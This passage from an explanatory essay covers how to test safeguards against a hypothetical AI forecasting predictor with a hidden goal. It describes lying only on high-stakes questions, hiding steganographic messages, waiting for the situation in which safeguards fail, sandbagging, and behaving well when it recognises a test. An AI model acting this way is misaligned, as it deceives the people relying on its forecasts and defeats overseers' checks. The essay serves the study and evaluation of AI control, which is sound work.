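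Suppose the stand-in says 10% whenever the risk of an outbreak is 30%, and the agency's safeguard is an alarm that goes off at the eleventh outbreak on a list of pivotal questions. At a risk of 30%, the eleventh outbreak should come after about 37 questions. If the agency had run a campaign each time, the risk would have been 5% and it could have expected about two outbreaks. The alarm works, but only after about nine avoidable outbreaks. Good coverage here means that the test measures this damage well, even though the damage may still be too high. The agency could then test whether a second forecaster would catch the lie sooner.

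Testers can measure far less when the forecast is about whether a dam will stand for thirty years. They can find out how often a false answer changes the council's decision and how often a second forecaster objects. But they can't find out whether the second forecaster is good at thirty-year forecasts, and the outcome will come too late to expose the lie. Old cases help only a little, because if testers ask about a dam as it stood in 1990, a model that has read about its collapse can give an accurate forecast from memory.

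### Withheld answers and explanations

To test safeguards against withheld research answers, a laboratory could use problems that it has solved but not published. Testers would tell the stand-in to withhold the best approach, then see whether a researcher can find it with the help of a second system or extra training. This covers problems that resemble the solved ones, but not necessarily open questions. A single audit also gives little evidence of how often the safeguards would work. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, counting those in the trial game, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

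Testing misleading explanations requires human readers, who should resemble the people who will use the predictor. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the best at resisting persuasion. Results from students may therefore not apply to engineers.

To test for omissions, the council could give one group of engineers an honest report on a dam and another group a report in which every sentence is true but the worrying facts are missing. Suppose 90% of the first group and 70% of the second would approve the repairs. Testers would need about 60 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the one-sided report lowered approval only to 85%, they would need about 680 per group, and few councils could find that many. Testers can detect a very misleading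 report this way, but they will often miss a small effect that could still decide a close vote.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts and hidden messages

A bank can't let testers start a panic to see how its depositors react. Experiments with small groups playing for real money might give some idea, but each depositor's choice depends on what thousands of others seem likely to do, and that may change with the size of the crowd. Even in a perfect simulation, the safeguards would find no false forecast to catch, because forecasts of 10% and 90% for the startup would both come true. Testers would have to compare what happens to startups after each announcement, which would mean experimenting on the startups as well as the predictor.

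Hidden messages are easier to test for when testers know who might receive them. If the possible receiver is the agency's purchasing agent, testers can measure the steganographic gap, which compares how much the agent and a trusted model gain from the same text. Anwar and colleagues base this measure on an old puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. Even if the letters look innocent, the plan is useful only if it changes what the prisoners do, so the warden can look for that change if he knows which prisoner to watch. If the agency publishes its forecasts, any system that reads them could be the receiver, and testers can't watch them all.

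### Where a restriction does more than a test

A limit on the predictor's output can work even if nobody knows the hidden goal. For example, releasing only a yes or no leaves little room for a hidden message to any receiver, including one nobody has thought of. The limit also holds for a predictor far more capable than the stand-in, as long as the predictor can't influence the code that enforces the limit.

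Similarly, if the agency asks for one forecast that assumes a campaign and one that assumes none, testers don't need to simulate how people would react to a single announcement.

Restrictions mostly can't screen out false forecasts, because a forecast of 10% has the same form whether it is honest or not. Allowing only yes-or-no answers doesn't solve this, since a false answer can get a campaign cancelled just as well as a false percentage can. The agency therefore needs tests for false forecasts, though restrictions are the better protection against long hidden messages.

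### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose testers run a stand-in 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards really failed in a share *p* of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a predictor fails on 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely, so after 300 clean runs testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives this upper limit approximately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

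A rate of 1% allows 10 failures in 1,000 uses. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 runs without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need 29,956. That many runs are feasible when code makes the decision, but not when a committee has to spend an afternoon on each one.

The bound also depends on what counts as a run. As Kaur points out, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last, has made one attempt. Similar runs count for less too. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each, the results within a scenario will tend to agree. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

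1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of versions and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 158, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten versions always gave the same result, the 300 runs would be worth only 30 and the limit would be about 9.5%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

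### A model that acts only on rare occasions

The assumption of independence matters most for a predictor that lies only on selected questions. Only five of the health agency's 10,000 questions were pivotal. If testers drew 300 of the 10,000 at random, they would have an 86% chance of missing all five. In that case, a predictor that lied only on pivotal questions would pass without having to hide anything. All 300 answers would be evidence about its behaviour on ordinary questions, and adding more ordinary questions wouldn't help.

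A control evaluation partly avoids this problem because testers can tell the stand-in to attempt harm in every run. The 1% limit then applies to attempts, so a predictor that makes few attempts will have few successes, provided that its attempts are like a random sample of those in the test. Safeguards with a 1% failure rate might fail at random, but they might instead always fail in one situation that makes up 1% of the test, such as when the second forecaster is out of service. A predictor that recognised this situation and waited for it would succeed every time.

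Testers should therefore look at where the safeguards come closest to failing, as well as at the average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this for harmful replies. They estimate the probability that each test question will produce a harmful reply, even if no sampled reply was harmful. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst case among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

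Extrapolating from test results works if risk rises smoothly from ordinary questions to the worst ones and the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. Both assumptions fail if the predictor is completely honest until a question is pivotal and the test contains no pivotal questions, and the test results then show no trend to extrapolate.

### How realistic the stand-ins are

Researchers often call stand-ins "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose three requirements for a good one. It should show the planted behaviour when, and only when, it is supposed to, remain as capable as the model it came from, and produce text and internal activity that look natural. They list eleven earlier works, all of which measured whether the behaviour was present, but none of which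 fully measured whether the model could still hold a good conversation.

A re-examination of published stand-ins for AIs with hidden goals suggests that the way a stand-in was trained can limit what an audit of it shows. One set consisted of small models trained to follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their training had rewarded one-word answers, and some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who failed to find the rule by questioning such a model would learn little about a predictor that explains itself fluently.

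The way testers train a stand-in can make an audit method look better or worse than it is. Narrow training sometimes leaves traces that make the planted behaviour unusually easy to find in a model's internal activity. But when Wang and colleagues re-tested 19 stand-ins, one tool for reading that activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, so damaged stand-ins made the tool look worse than it was. Those stand-ins came from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which found that how easily auditors could read a planted behaviour varied substantially with the training method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. A safeguard that inspects the predictor's internal activity therefore needs testing on several stand-ins made in different ways. Test results for safeguards that look only at answers, such as a second forecaster, depend less on how the stand-in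 was made.

Testers also need to check that the stand-in is dangerous. Kaur recommends a positive control, which in medicine is a sample known to contain what the test should detect. Here, testers could run the stand-in with the safeguards switched off. If the agency still makes the right decisions, the stand-in is too weak, and a clean result with the safeguards on is very little evidence that they work.

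The strength of the stand-in largely determines how much evidence a pass provides that the safeguards are good. Suppose a strong stand-in would succeed in 90% of attempts against bad safeguards and 10% against good ones. A single failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the safeguards are good. If a weak stand-in would succeed in 15% of attempts against bad safeguards and 10% against good ones, a failed attempt is only 1.06 times as likely if the safeguards are good. Testers can't run this comparison for a predictor more capable than any model they have.

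### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. It includes an example from a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, published in September 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model answered questions after being told that a high score could lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model's reasoning included the questions of whether this was a test of alignment and whether it should do badly on purpose.

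Newer measurements suggest that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Stronger models released since then can probably do at least as well.

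These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't measure whether a model would consider unprompted that it might be in a test, or change its behaviour as a result, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which mentioning the test had little effect on models' behaviour, and other work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

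Some of this disagreement may come from treating all recognition of tests as the same. A model might suspect that it is being tested on formatting or on safety, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the total amount of recognition can change while the part relevant to safety stays the same. In a case Anthropic reported in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

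Most tests can be fooled by a model that behaves well when it detects the test. Control evaluations are less vulnerable to this because the testers instruct the predictor's stand-in to do harm. But if they use the real predictor as its own stand-in, and it has a hidden goal, it could deliberately play the part badly so that the safeguards look adequate. Using a separate model avoids this problem, but that model may be less capable.

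*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests that models can't distinguish from real settings. Unlike most tasks, forecasting can meet this requirement, because a real question can also be the test. The agency can ask about next month's flu cases because it needs the forecast, then score the answer when the figures arrive. The predictor could still choose to lie only on high-stakes questions, so the agency would have to score those too.

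### What a pass and a fail each add

Passing a control evaluation supports deploying the predictor for the use that testers examined. If the safeguards hold in 300 independent runs on flu questions, using a stand-in for the predictor that does damage when the safeguards are off, the agency has good reason to expect few harmful decisions about flu. But the agency has learned almost nothing about whether the predictor is honest or whether the council should trust it about dams. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result on one kind of question establishes no limit on failures in another unless something connects the two.

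The same clean result is also less reassuring when failures have to be rarer. Suppose the agency wants to know whether its safeguards fail in 1% of attempts or 0.5%. A clean result in 520 runs is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur calculates that if a mistaken deployment would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seemed equally likely at first, the agency would need 915 clean runs to justify deployment in the first case and 9,204 in the second.

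A fail is usually more specific than a pass, because it shows that a particular stand-in got a particular kind of harm past the safeguards, and other testers can repeat the result. This is a strong reason not to deploy the predictor behind those safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the predictor has a hidden goal. If the stand-in was unusually strong and the real predictor is much weaker, the predictor may still be safe to use for now. The agency would need evidence that it is weaker, which the predictor could fake by sandbagging.

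Developers will normally respond to a failed evaluation by repairing the safeguards and testing again, which makes a later pass harder to interpret. Suppose the repairs don't help and the failure rate stays at 1%. Each new series of 300 runs has a 5% chance of showing no failures by luck, so a developer has about a 40% chance of getting a pass within ten series.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that suits this cycle of testing and repair. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure not seen before. The idea goes back to a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of animals seen. If six kinds of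 failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 0.6%.

In the new version, testers can treat a failure as already seen if an existing repair would prevent it, and the limit stays valid no matter when they stop testing. The basic method needs independent samples from real use, though Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to other samples if testers know how these differ from real use. The basic method also needs someone who can recognise a failure, which for a forecast usually means waiting for the outcome.
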